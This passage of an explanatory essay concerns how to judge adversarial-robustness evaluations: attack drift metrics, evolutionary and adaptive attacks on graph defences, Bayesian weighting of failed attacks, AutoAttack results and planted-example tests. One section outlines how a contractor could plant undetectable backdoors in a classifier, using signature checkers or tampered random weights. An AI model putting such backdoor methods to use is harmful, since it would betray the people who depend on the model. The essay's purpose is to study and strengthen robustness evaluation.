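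For each correctly classified image, they take the logit margin M between the true class and its closest rival on the original image, and keep that rival fixed. The gradient of this margin at the original image gives a linear prediction, L, of how far the margin can fall within the radius. For a Euclidean radius r and a gradient g, L is r times the length of g. They also measure D₁, the drop after one step in the predicted direction, and Dₖ, the largest drop that the attack found with k steps. Dₖ is never smaller than D₁ because the one-step result is included when choosing the largest drop.

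Dividing by L gives three coordinates:

- slack, λ = M / L, the original margin measured in predicted drops
- one-step shortfall, κ = (L − D₁) / L, how far the single step fell short of the prediction
- drift, ρ = (Dₖ − D₁) / L, how much further the longer search lowered the margin.

The margin after the attack is M − Dₖ. Adding and subtracting L and D₁ turns this into

M − Dₖ = M − L + (L − D₁) − (Dₖ − D₁) = L(λ − 1 + κ − ρ).

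Dividing by L gives the normalised margin after the attack:

m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ.

The prediction survives if m is positive. For an image with a slack of 1.5 and a shortfall of 0.2, m = 0.7 − ρ, where ρ is the drift. If the attack reaches a drift of 0.4, m is 0.3 and the prediction survives. If it reaches a drift of 0.9, m is −0.2 and the prediction fails. If the predicted drop is 2 logits, the original margin is 3 logits and the single step lowers it to 1.4. The longer search then lowers it to 0.6 at a drift of 0.4, or to −0.4 at a drift of 0.9.

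The coordinates do not depend on the scale of the logits, which removes one of the main obstacles to comparing margins between models. At a fixed radius, the original image and the single step determine slack and shortfall, so a longer search can change only drift. The search gap is L times the difference between the maximum drift, which a perfect search would reach, and the drift the search reached.

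### Forty-two image encoders

Huang and his co-authors tested 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise 100 kinds of object. They then attacked the same 994 images with PGD at a Euclidean radius of 0.25, using a short attack of 10 steps and a long one of 200. Both attacks had five restarts for each of two step sizes.

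ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, kept 60.1 percent of its correct predictions under the short attack and 8.4 percent under the long one. The short attack therefore changed at most 44 percent of the non-robust predictions. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer that learned its features without labels, lost only 2.0 points between the short attack and the long one. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points.

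The survival rate under the short attack did not predict which encoders would collapse. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. The median drift under the short attack had a correlation of +0.811. The correlation was only +0.580 when the same extra drop was measured in raw logits, and +0.488 when it was divided by the original margin instead of L. Many of the encoders are closely related, which makes the +0.811 estimate less certain, and the 95 percent interval that allows for this ran from +0.42 to +0.95. In a separate set of 11 encoders, the correlation was +0.882.

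Drift could help evaluators choose which encoders to test with the 200-step attack. The attacks took about 2 GPU-hours with 10 steps and 41 with 200. If an evaluator could run the 200-step attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 that collapsed. Choosing those with the highest survival rates would find 5, and choosing at random would find between 4 and 5 on average.

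Two predictions with the same margin after a short attack can respond very differently to more steps. If shortfall and drift are both zero, the margin fell as the gradient predicted. If both are 0.8, the single step lowered the margin much less than predicted, and the longer search made up the difference by moving in other directions. Both cases give the same m because shortfall and drift cancel in the formula. But in the second case the margin changes along curved paths, and more steps may lower it further.

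Huang's group checked this on five encoders by running 500 attack steps on images that had survived 200. When shortfall and drift were both below 0.3, none of the 478 surviving predictions failed. When both were above 0.7, 79 of 283 failed, or 28 percent, so 200 steps had not been enough to find every successful attack, at least for predictions in this second group.

Low drift alone does not make a model robust. The researchers retrained part of Swin-B, another transformer, with two methods. The first reduced median drift by 1.02 but reduced median slack by 0.60, and survival under a 50-step attack rose by 7.5 points. The second reduced median drift by only 0.54 but preserved the slack, and survival rose by 25.7 points.

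The results come mostly from standard encoders and very small radii. In a second series of tests, which limited the change to each pixel, the main radius was 0.375/255, less than half of the smallest brightness step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. As the radius grew from 0.25/255 to 1/255, the correlation between drift and later collapse fell from +0.842 to +0.388. At the largest radius, the typical encoder kept only 6 percent of its predictions after ten steps, which left little room for further collapse.

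Four adversarially trained encoders showed no collapse between 10 and 200 steps. Their median slack was 4.3 to 39.2 higher than that of standard encoders of the same design, so the attack would have needed a very large drift to flip a typical prediction at this radius. It is still unknown whether drift predicts collapse in robust models at the larger radii where they begin to fail.

### Evolutionary search on graphs

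On graphs, more attack steps may not help if the gradient points to the wrong edges. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to an edge, which can have the opposite sign to the effect of adding or removing that edge. It also treats each edge separately, but two changes that each lower a node's margin may raise it when made together.

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) therefore replaces the gradient with an evolutionary search. The search starts with 1,024 random lists of edges to add or remove, none longer than the radius allows. It applies each list to the graph and measures the classifier's accuracy. The lists that lower accuracy the most become parents, and the search makes new lists by joining sections from different parents and replacing a few edges at random. It concentrates these replacements on nodes that the classifier still gets right. After 500 rounds, it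 has tried about half a million altered graphs.

They compared EvA with PRBCD, the leading gradient attack, which Geisler and his co-authors introduced along with the tanh margin. The table shows the accuracy of a graph convolutional network on Cora-ML, which was 81.1 percent before the attack. The radius is a percentage of the edges that touch the nodes under attack.

| Radius | After PRBCD | After EvA |
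|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| 15% | 52.7% | 37.7% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% |

At a radius of 5 percent, PRBCD achieved barely half of EvA's drop in accuracy. It needed a radius of 15 percent to lower accuracy as much as EvA did at 5 percent. A reader who sees only that accuracy fell from 66 to 53 percent therefore can't tell whether the evaluator tripled the radius or used a better search.

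The difference between the attacks also varied between models. At a radius of 15 percent, a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, had an accuracy of 39.9 percent under PRBCD and 9.4 percent under EvA. The graph convolutional network's accuracy fell by 15 points between the two attacks, about half as much. Adversarial training against PRBCD helped against both attacks. At a radius of 10 percent, it raised the convolutional network's accuracy by 5.6 points under PRBCD and 7.1 points under EvA.

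When Akhondzadeh and his co-authors gave the gradient attack PRBCD more steps and let it consider more edges at once, its results hardly changed, while EvA kept improving with more candidates and more rounds. PRBCD levelled off far above the accuracy that another search could reach at the same radius, so a plateau alone does not show that a stronger attack would fail. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a training method for image classifiers, reports that extra PGD steps and restarts barely lowered robust accuracy, and takes this as a sign that the attack had reached its potential. That may be true of the networks in that paper, whose evaluation also used AutoAttack.

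EvA's results depended on how it organised the search. On a much larger citation network with a radius of 5 percent, attacking all the target nodes together reduced accuracy to 65.2 percent, while dividing them into groups and attacking one group after another reduced it to 51.6 percent. Dividing the nodes rules out most combinations of edges, including perhaps the best one, but makes the remaining combinations easier to search.

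### When margins reveal an unfinished search

When EvA attacks a whole set of nodes, it does slightly better by minimising accuracy directly than by minimising the tanh margin. Minimising accuracy does not work for a single node, because accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1. Every combination of edge changes that fails to flip the label gets the same score, so the search cannot favour those that come closer to flipping it. Akhondzadeh et al. therefore used the tanh margin for single nodes. With up to ten edge changes per node on Cora-ML, EvA failed on 2 nodes, compared with 16 for PRBCD, although PRBCD did better with only one edge change per node.

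An evaluator who looks only at the success rate can also miss an attack's progress. Suppose two predictions both have a normalised margin of 0.6 after 10 steps. The first margin falls to 0.35 after 50 steps and 0.15 after 200, while the second stays at 0.6. The success rate is zero at every stage, but the margins show that the search on the first prediction was still making progress when it stopped.

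Margins are most informative when the attack is still lowering them on predictions that have not yet flipped. In the coordinates of Huang and colleagues, a prediction that survives with margin m fails later if the drift grows by at least m. High drift and a small remaining margin therefore suggest that a prediction is more likely to fail later. They tested this on 21,636 predictions that had survived 10 steps, of which 7,896 failed within 200, and scored each prediction by its drift minus its remaining margin. When one later failure and one later survivor were picked at random, the failure had the higher score 82 percent of the time.

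A margin that has stopped falling is only weak evidence that the search is complete, because the attack may have lost its gradient or become stuck, as PRBCD did, before the margin reached its true minimum. Drift has the same weakness. It is zero whenever an attack makes no progress after its first step, even if the margin could fall much further. When Lee and Chandrakasan attacked a small CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, the predictions that survived had the largest margins and looked safest, but 78 percent of them flipped when the attack targeted the runner-up class instead.

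## Whether a failed attack is evidence of robustness

When an attack leaves a prediction unchanged, Zhao points out, the model may be robust or the search may have missed a better perturbation. Researchers who treat the failure as a sign of robustness usually rely on an argument like this:

1. If the prediction had an adversarial example, a strong attack would probably find one.
2. This attack was strong.
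3. It found none.
4. Therefore the prediction is probably robust.

People reason this way all the time. Someone who searches a drawer thoroughly without finding any keys can conclude that the keys are elsewhere.

An attack's failure is easy to confirm, although a programming error can also cause it. A strong attack would probably succeed against a non-robust prediction, almost by definition, if "strong" means that the attack finds an adversarial example for most such predictions. The argument for robustness therefore depends mainly on whether this attack was strong against this model. Even if it was, the conclusion follows only if robustness was reasonably likely before the attack.

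### How much weight a failure deserves

Let p be the probability that a prediction is robust, as judged before the attack, and let β be the attack's power. A robust prediction always survives, and a non-robust one survives with probability 1 − β. Bayes' rule then gives

P(robust | attack failed) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − β)).

Suppose 300 of 1,000 correct predictions are robust, so p = 0.3. An attack with a power of 0.5 flips 350 of the 700 non-robust predictions and leaves 650 predictions unchanged, of which 300, or 46 percent, are robust. An attack with a power of 0.95 flips 665 and leaves 335 unchanged, of which 90 percent are robust. The table shows the probability that a prediction is robust after an attack on it fails, for three values of p.

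| Probability before the attack | Power 0 | Power 0.5 | Power 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 51% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 99% |

A failed attack multiplies the odds of robustness by 1/(1 − β), which is 2 when the power β is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.95. If robustness was initially very unlikely, even a factor of 20 does not settle whether the model is robust.

The same arithmetic applies to whole defences. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas for making a classifier robust, of which 5 work, and a standard attack breaks 86 of the other 95. The researchers publish the 14 defences that survive. The attack has a power of about 90 percent, yet 9 of the 14 published defences do not work. If the researchers also adjusted each idea until the standard attack failed, the attack's power against the published defences would be lower.

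### Repeated failures and shared blind spots

Failures of several attacks can be strong evidence of robustness, but only if the attacks miss different non-robust predictions. Suppose five attacks each have a power of 0.5, and each misses a non-robust prediction independently of the others. The chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, so with a prior probability of robustness of p = 0.3, the probability after five failures is 0.93. If all five attacks miss exactly the same predictions, the last four failures add no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.46, its value after one failure.

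Real attacks usually fall between these extremes. If each of the last four attacks catches only 10 percent of the non-robust predictions that the earlier ones missed, the probability after five failures is 0.57.

Testing more inputs with the same attack has a similar limit. Suppose a new defence has a 0.3 probability of making every prediction robust and otherwise makes none robust. There is a 90 percent chance that the evaluator's attack has a power of 0.95 against this kind of defence, and a 10 percent chance that it has no power. After one failure, the probability that the defence works is 0.75. After 1,000 failures it is 0.81, and further failures cannot raise it, because an attack with no power would also fail on every input. Lowering the chance that the attack has no power from 10 to 1 percent would raise the probability to 0.98, but this requires evidence about the attack, such as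 a test on a model with a known weakness.

A failed attack is some evidence of robustness as long as the attack's power, its chance of finding an adversarial example when one exists, is above zero. The failure is then more likely for a robust prediction than for a non-robust one. This evidence may be very weak or very strong, depending on the power, which most evaluations do not report. Günnemann's advice to treat every unresolved prediction as non-robust is sensible when planning for the worst case, but it is not an estimate of how likely that case is.

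### The Jaccard filter

Research on image classifiers has shown that evaluators can badly misjudge an attack's strength. Mujkanovic and colleagues recount that history. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven of nine defences that relied, at least implicitly, on obfuscated gradients, which give an attack no useful direction to follow. Researchers then came to expect evaluators to use adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence under test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 that these are also easy to get wrong.

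Research on graphs mostly ignored this experience, as one popular defence shows. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed that attacks on citation networks tend to link the target to papers with very different vocabulary. They measured this with the Jaccard similarity, the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. When they ran Nettack on a paper with three links, it removed a link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

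Their defence deletes every link between papers with a similarity of zero, then trains a graph convolutional network on the remaining graph. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed, going from 80.9 to 80.7 percent on Cora-ML and from 69.5 to 69.6 percent on CiteSeer.

Wu and his co-authors tested the filter with four attacks on 40 papers, chosen in the same way as for the Nettack plot, and retrained the network on each altered graph. Besides FGSM and Nettack, they used JSMA, which ranks changes by their effect on the class scores, and their own IG-JSMA. The latter averages the gradient over the whole path from an absent edge to a present one, because the gradient at either end can be misleading. The results on Cora-ML, with margins measured in probabilities, were:

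| Attack | Average margin, no filter | Average margin, filter | Correct, no filter | Correct, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −0.833 | 0.299 | 2.5% | 62.5% |
| JSMA | −0.828 | 0.419 | 0% | 77.5% |
| Nettack | −0.839 | 0.242 | 2.5% | 60.0% |
| IG-JSMA | −0.897 | 0.397 | 0% | 75.0% |

Both measures improved substantially with the filter. The average margin on the clean graph was 0.693, so Nettack lowered it by 1.53 without the filter and by about 0.45 with it, assuming the filter left the clean margins unchanged.

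Wu and colleagues took the similar results as some indication that all four attacks target similar edges and that the defence is "attack-independent". But if the attacks target similar edges, their failures are not independent. The filter leaves edges between papers that share at least one word, and all four attacks could miss harmful edges of this kind. Their failures would then provide little more evidence than the failure of one attack.

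The filter also changed which attack was strongest. IG-JSMA did the most damage to the undefended network, but with the filter it left 30 of the 40 papers correctly classified, while Nettack left 24. With only 40 papers, part of that difference may be due to chance.

Mujkanovic and his co-authors adapted Nettack by restricting it to links that would survive the filter. Gradient attacks only had to be run through the filter, because a link that the filter deletes has a gradient of zero. Developing a first working attack took about half an hour. The adapted attacks had to choose links between papers with some words in common, but these links joined papers on the same topic no more often than the links chosen by attacks on an undefended network. A similarity above zero was therefore a poor sign that a link was harmless.

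The researchers also built a version of the filter for numerical attributes and tested it on a citation network of about 170,000 papers. It provided some protection against an attack that ignored the filter, but under an adaptive attack it did slightly worse than no defence. The test used a single random seed, so this small difference may not be reliable.

### Seven graph defences under adaptive attack

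The Jaccard filter was one of seven defences that Mujkanovic and his co-authors attacked. They first surveyed 49 published defences and grouped them by how they worked. Before running any experiments, they picked one defence from most groups, usually the most cited. They left out adversarial training, partly because adaptive poisoning attacks on it would require a lot of computation.

| Defence | How it works | How the researchers adapted the attack |
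|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes links between dissimilar nodes | Considered only links that survive the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Simplifies the table of links | Favoured links that survive the simplification |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph during training | Attacked several copies with different random seeds |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes | Kept the similarity cut-off from blocking the gradient |
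| RGCN | Gives less weight to uncertain features | Applied gradient attacks directly |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered attributes | Held the randomness fixed and started from a graph that had fooled ProGNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median | Changed the calculation so that every possible link had a gradient |

The attack on SVD-GCN needed the most insight. This defence represents the graph as a matrix A, with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes, and replaces A with a low-rank approximation that keeps only the dominant patterns of links. Its designers observed that Nettack's changes mostly affect the finer patterns. The approximation therefore removes many of those changes, and gradients through it are too unstable to guide an attack.

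The researchers avoided that gradient by estimating how much of each change would survive. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the dominant patterns. Its diagonal entry Pᵢᵢ measures how much of a change involving node i remains after the projection. They gave a link between nodes i and j the weight

Wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ) / 2

and approximated the defence's response to a set of changes δA as

LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ W,

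where LRA is the low-rank approximation and ∘ multiplies matching entries. If a link's weight is 0.9, adding it has nearly its full effect, whereas at 0.05 it has almost none. The attack used this shortcut only to search. The researchers then tested the altered graphs on the unmodified defence. The successful attacks mostly linked nodes that already had many neighbours. Developing the first working version took three days.

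Attacking ProGNN took more trial and error. Perturbations that worked against one trained copy often failed against another trained with a different random seed, so the attack used several copies and picked one at random at each step. It also left out a term in the training objective that took a lot of computation and hardly affected the defence. A direct attack on the training process stalled quickly unless it started from a graph that had already fooled an undefended network.

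To measure the effect of adaptation, the researchers compared these attacks with the usual non-adaptive ones, which search for perturbations on an undefended network and then apply them to the defence. They ran local and global attacks, before and after training, on Cora-ML and CiteSeer with five random splits each. Global attacks could change up to 15 percent of all edges. For local attacks, the researchers chose 120 nodes per split, with between 1 and 25 links each, and allowed up to twice as many changes as the node had links.

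They kept the strongest result at each radius and summarised each accuracy curve by the area under it. For global attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a classifier that ignores links, because below that level ignoring them is a better defence.

Adaptive attacks reduced this area by 40 percent on average, and the reduction was statistically significant in 85 percent of cases. Under global attack, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network, and most of the others did about the same as one. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24 percent when the attack could change 2 percent of the edges. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC remained more robust than the undefended network in some settings, but by less than originally reported.

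Poor implementation does not explain these results. Many defences performed badly with their published settings, so the researchers tuned each one to be as robust as possible against adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy, and tuned the undefended network in the same way. They think their robustness estimate is probably more accurate for the undefended network than for the defences, because many researchers have worked on attacks against undefended networks. If so, the defences may compare even less favourably than the results suggest.

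In all seven cases, the evaluators were wrong to claim that the attack was strong, or badly exaggerated its strength. The earlier attacks were strong against undefended networks, and evaluators assumed they would be equally strong against the defences. The other 42 defences may not all have the same problem. But the researchers did not choose the seven for being weak, and almost none of the 49 papers had used an adaptive attack.

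The study also gives a direct example of a shared blind spot. Mujkanovic and his co-authors published the altered graphs from all their attacks as a quick test for new defences. In 15 of 16 comparisons, an attack designed for a model damaged it more than any attack transferred from another model. If SVD-GCN were new and were tested on the graphs made for the other models, it would partly pass, even though an attack designed for it breaks it almost completely.

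### When standard attacks are enough

One could fairly object that these failures involved weak or unsuitable attacks, and that good standard attacks have a much better record on images. AutoAttack, the ensemble by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other the scale-free ratio of logits. The third, FAB, minimises the size of the perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries per image and uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients that defeat the other three do not affect it.

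Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percent. The original evaluations had therefore missed many adversarial examples. However, adversarial training was one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

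The public ranking RobustBench makes it possible to check how well AutoAttack's results have lasted, because it lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each model beside AutoAttack's result. Its CIFAR-10 ranking for a radius of 8/255 contains 98 models besides an ordinary network, the newest from 2024. For 93 of them, the two figures differ by at most 0.13 percentage points. The exceptions are:

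| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% |

All five have unusual components. MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of internal features from their average, a neural ODE computes part of the network by solving a differential equation, and MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of two classifiers. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer passes on only its largest values. The stronger attack on MeanSparse replaced the suppression step with a smoother operation when computing gradients. For the neural ODE, evaluators also used perturbations made for the ordinary network it was based on, and reduced its accuracy to 64.20 percent, below the 66.56 percent listed for the ordinary network.

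These corrections change the ranking. AutoAttack's figures would put the larger MeanSparse network first, but the strongest known attacks put it second, behind the network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which has a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent. On CIFAR-100, an attack adapted to MeanSparse also moved it from first place to second, lowering its robust accuracy from 44.78 to 42.25 percent. The model now in first place lost only 0.01 points, to 42.66 percent, under a newer attack called MALT.

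The close agreement for the other 93 CIFAR-10 models is weaker evidence than it seems. For 82 of them the two figures are identical, which may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack. For the remaining 11, the developers added one more attack to AutoAttack, which lowered the figure slightly.

One entry provides better evidence because it also has a certificate. This small network classifies 44.73 percent of the images correctly before AutoAttack and 32.64 percent after it, and its developers proved that at least 32.24 percent are robust. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 0.40 percent of the images. AutoAttack's power against this network was at least 12.09/12.49, or 97 percent, and at least 98.8 percent of the surviving predictions are robust. But the developers trained this network to be easy to verify, and AutoAttack may be less powerful against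 other networks.

Claims about the robustness of adversarially trained models also tend to be modest. Bartoldson et al. note that the best classifiers reach nearly 100 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but barely 70 percent robust accuracy. A claim of gradual progress to this level over years of work is easier to believe than a claim that a simple filter restores most of the lost accuracy at once, so it starts with a higher p in the formula.

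RobustBench argues that evaluators can mostly estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if they apply restrictions meant to exclude defences that only make gradient attacks ineffective. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and are inherently impossible to standardise. RobustBench still welcomes them, partly because developers might otherwise tailor their defences to AutoAttack. It also flags models for which AutoAttack's result may be unreliable.

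The evidence therefore supports the claim that AutoAttack is strong against adversarially trained image classifiers built from standard components, and its failure against such a classifier is substantial evidence of robustness. A failure is much weaker evidence when the model has a new kind of component, and there is no comparable record for graphs.

### Attackers with limits of their own

A second objection is that real attackers can miss adversarial examples too. Mujkanovic et al. acknowledge that non-adaptive attacks matter for security, since an attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and its data. If the best available attacks all fail, a fraudster will probably fail too, even if an adversarial example exists.

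This argument supports only the weaker conclusion that certain attackers will probably fail, while robustness means that there is nothing for any attacker to find. An organisation that only needs protection from known attackers may be satisfied with the weaker conclusion, but it has to test with attacks at least as good as theirs. The tests of the Jaccard filter did not meet this standard. An attacker could get past the filter without access to the model's weights, using only the public information that the filter ignored any pair of papers with a word in common. An attacker can also wait for better methods, since a deployed model may stay the same for years.

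### Weaknesses that no efficient attack can find

The attacks on graph defences failed because nobody had yet designed better ones. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that every efficient attack can fail on a classifier that isn't robust. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can have an adversarial example near every input even though no efficient algorithm can find any.

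"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by altering it slightly. The bank can test the classifier as thoroughly as it likes before using it.

One construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. It adds to the network a signature checker that overrides the normal label whenever the signature is valid. The company can therefore flip any decision by replacing those digits with a valid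 signature.

Anyone without the secret signing key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the checker changes the label. If the original classifier was perfectly robust, the altered one has an adversarial example near every input, yet any efficient attack has practically no chance of finding one. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Someone who inspected the network might notice the signature checker but still could not find an adversarial example.

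A second construction is undetectable even to an inspector with all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks that compute

f(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ),

where the training procedure draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Because of this pattern, adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. The sum then changes sign too, and so does the label. The company can follow the prescribed training procedure exactly, since it tampers only with the random numbers.

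This proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers use the same kind of problem to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If the assumption holds, no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one. This means no efficient attack can succeed noticeably more often on backdoored networks, since it could then be used to tell them apart. A failed attack is therefore equally likely with or without the backdoor, so in this case it is correct to claim that a failure provides no evidence about whether there is one.

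The same obstacle applies to certificates. A certificate for a backdoored prediction is invalid if its radius is large enough to include the backdoor's perturbation. An efficient method that could certify honest networks of this kind at that radius would therefore distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. If such certificates do succeed on the networks that some training method produces, nobody can plant a perfectly hidden backdoor of that size in them.

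These results concern weaknesses planted deliberately, and do not show how often ordinary training produces weaknesses that are equally hard to find. The fully hidden backdoors work in networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights, whereas most networks learn all their weights. Goldwasser and her co-authors leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the training of all the weights. An evaluator who trained the model personally, with trustworthy software and random numbers, has little reason to worry about planted backdoors.

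A bank that must rely on an outside company could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company followed the procedure. It could also average the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of each input, as in randomised smoothing. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging limits the effect of small perturbations, whoever trained the classifier. It protects only against perturbations that are small compared with the noise, and more noise lowers accuracy. A company that knows the noise level in advance can plant a backdoor that uses larger perturbations.

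## Ways to test the attack itself

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the attack is more powerful, but evaluators can rarely calculate an attack's power. For some models, certificates can bound it. Otherwise, evaluators can run the attack on a deliberately non-robust network, look for signs that the search went wrong, or compare the attack with the best known results. A method from 2026 plants mislabelled images in the training data and attacks the trained network on those images.

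### Planted adversarial examples

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), proposed a test in which every input has an adversarial example that the evaluator knows about. For an image classifier with a defence, the evaluator does the following for each test image:

1. Generate 999 random images inside the perturbation set, all at least slightly short of its edge, and one image at the edge, which changes every pixel value by the full radius.
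2. Run these images and the original through every layer of the network except the last, and record the outputs.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has only two classes. Train it to give the original and the inner images one label and the edge image the other.
4. Move the new layer's threshold close to the edge image, so that few other points share its label, and rescale the logits to the range they had in the original network.
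5. Attack the altered network, using the code and settings from the defence's original evaluation.

The edge image belongs to the perturbation set and has a different label from the original, so it is an adversarial example. If the new layer cannot separate the two groups perfectly, the evaluator skips the image. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Since every prediction is non-robust, this share is also the attack's power against the altered networks.

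The score means little if the planted examples are too easy to find, so Zimmermann and his co-authors also tried 400 random perturbations per image. They advise starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The test gets harder with more inner images and easier with more edge images. An attack passes if it scores at least 95 percent and clearly beats random search.

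Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. The original evaluations of 11 defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack scored 4 percent. During the attack, their evaluation code kept updating the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them, and this changed the network's behaviour. Fixing the error and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 100 percent. The same changes reduced the actual defence's robust accuracy from 60.15 percent to at most 1 percent.

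The other, by Yang and colleagues, included a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack has to both change the label and get past the detector. The evaluator therefore plants an example that the detector accepts. But if the detector rarely rejects anything in the altered network, an attack could pass the test without accounting for the detector. To check for this, the researchers added an inverted test, which requires the attack to find an example that the detector rejects. The original attack did not account for the detector and scored 26 percent on the regular test and 63 percent on the inverted one. A new attack that did scored 99 percent and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

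A critic can use this test to fault an evaluation without breaking the defence. Zimmermann and his co-authors compare this to finding a gap in a mathematical proof, which is usually much easier than disproving the theorem.

### From the altered network to the original

The test measures how well the attack works on altered networks, but an evaluator needs to know how well it works on the original. The altered networks keep every layer of the original except the last, so random preprocessing or vanishing gradients in the shared layers should hinder the attack on both. But the new last layer has only two classes, and the planted examples may be easier or harder to find than the original network's adversarial examples.

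In one case, the attack that did best on the test was also the strongest on the original network. Against a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, PGD left a robust accuracy of 32.32 percent, AutoPGD (the self-tuning version in AutoAttack) 8.16 percent, and FAB 0.71 percent. As the test got harder, the scores of PGD and AutoPGD fell while FAB's stayed at 100 percent.

In other cases the test was misleading. Four of the improved attacks failed it even though they had broken the defences, and two flawed evaluations passed it. In one of these evaluations, the evaluators had set the attack to move away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so on some misclassified images it corrected the network's mistake. The test could not reveal this error because the altered networks classify every original image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy because random search succeeded on more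 than 75 percent of the images, even with 9,999 inner images.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, give figures that make it possible to compare the test score with power against the original defence. The defence combines predictions from several layers of a network, which sees noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. The original evaluation used AutoAttack and scored 60 percent on the planted-example test. On the actual defence, with CIFAR-10 and a radius of 8/255, AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 88.9 to 61.8 percent, while the researchers' best attacks lowered it to 10.9 percent. AutoAttack's power against the defence was therefore at most

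(88.9 − 61.8) / (88.9 − 10.9) = 35 percent.

On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives at most 32 percent. These figures are rough because the defence is random and the researchers attacked only 100 images per dataset. Even so, the 60 percent estimate of AutoAttack's power was far too high, although it was low enough to show that the evaluation needed a stronger attack.

The largest single improvement came from using a plain average, instead of the defence's own method, to combine predictions during the search. The researchers then applied the resulting perturbations to the real defence.

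The stronger attack also had a bug at first. It ran in several stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's result instead of the original image, so the total perturbation could be ten times the permitted radius. One of the defence's designers found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

Passing the planted-example test does not rule out adversarial examples that are unusually hard to find. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of 26 networks for testing verifiers, contains planted adversarial examples that strong attacks miss. Twenty-two of the networks have at least seven such examples, which tend to lie very close to the decision boundary. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a contest for verifiers, included a version of the benchmark in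 which every task has an adversarial example, so a verifier that reports a network as robust probably has a bug. *SoundnessBench* keeps only the examples that every attack missed, so it shows that such examples can exist in networks with standard components but not how common they are.

### Signs of a failed search

Evaluators can also look for problems in the search itself, without building new networks. One of the simplest checks, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends, is that the success rate rises with the radius. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, added six automatic checks for gradient attacks:

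| Indicator | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
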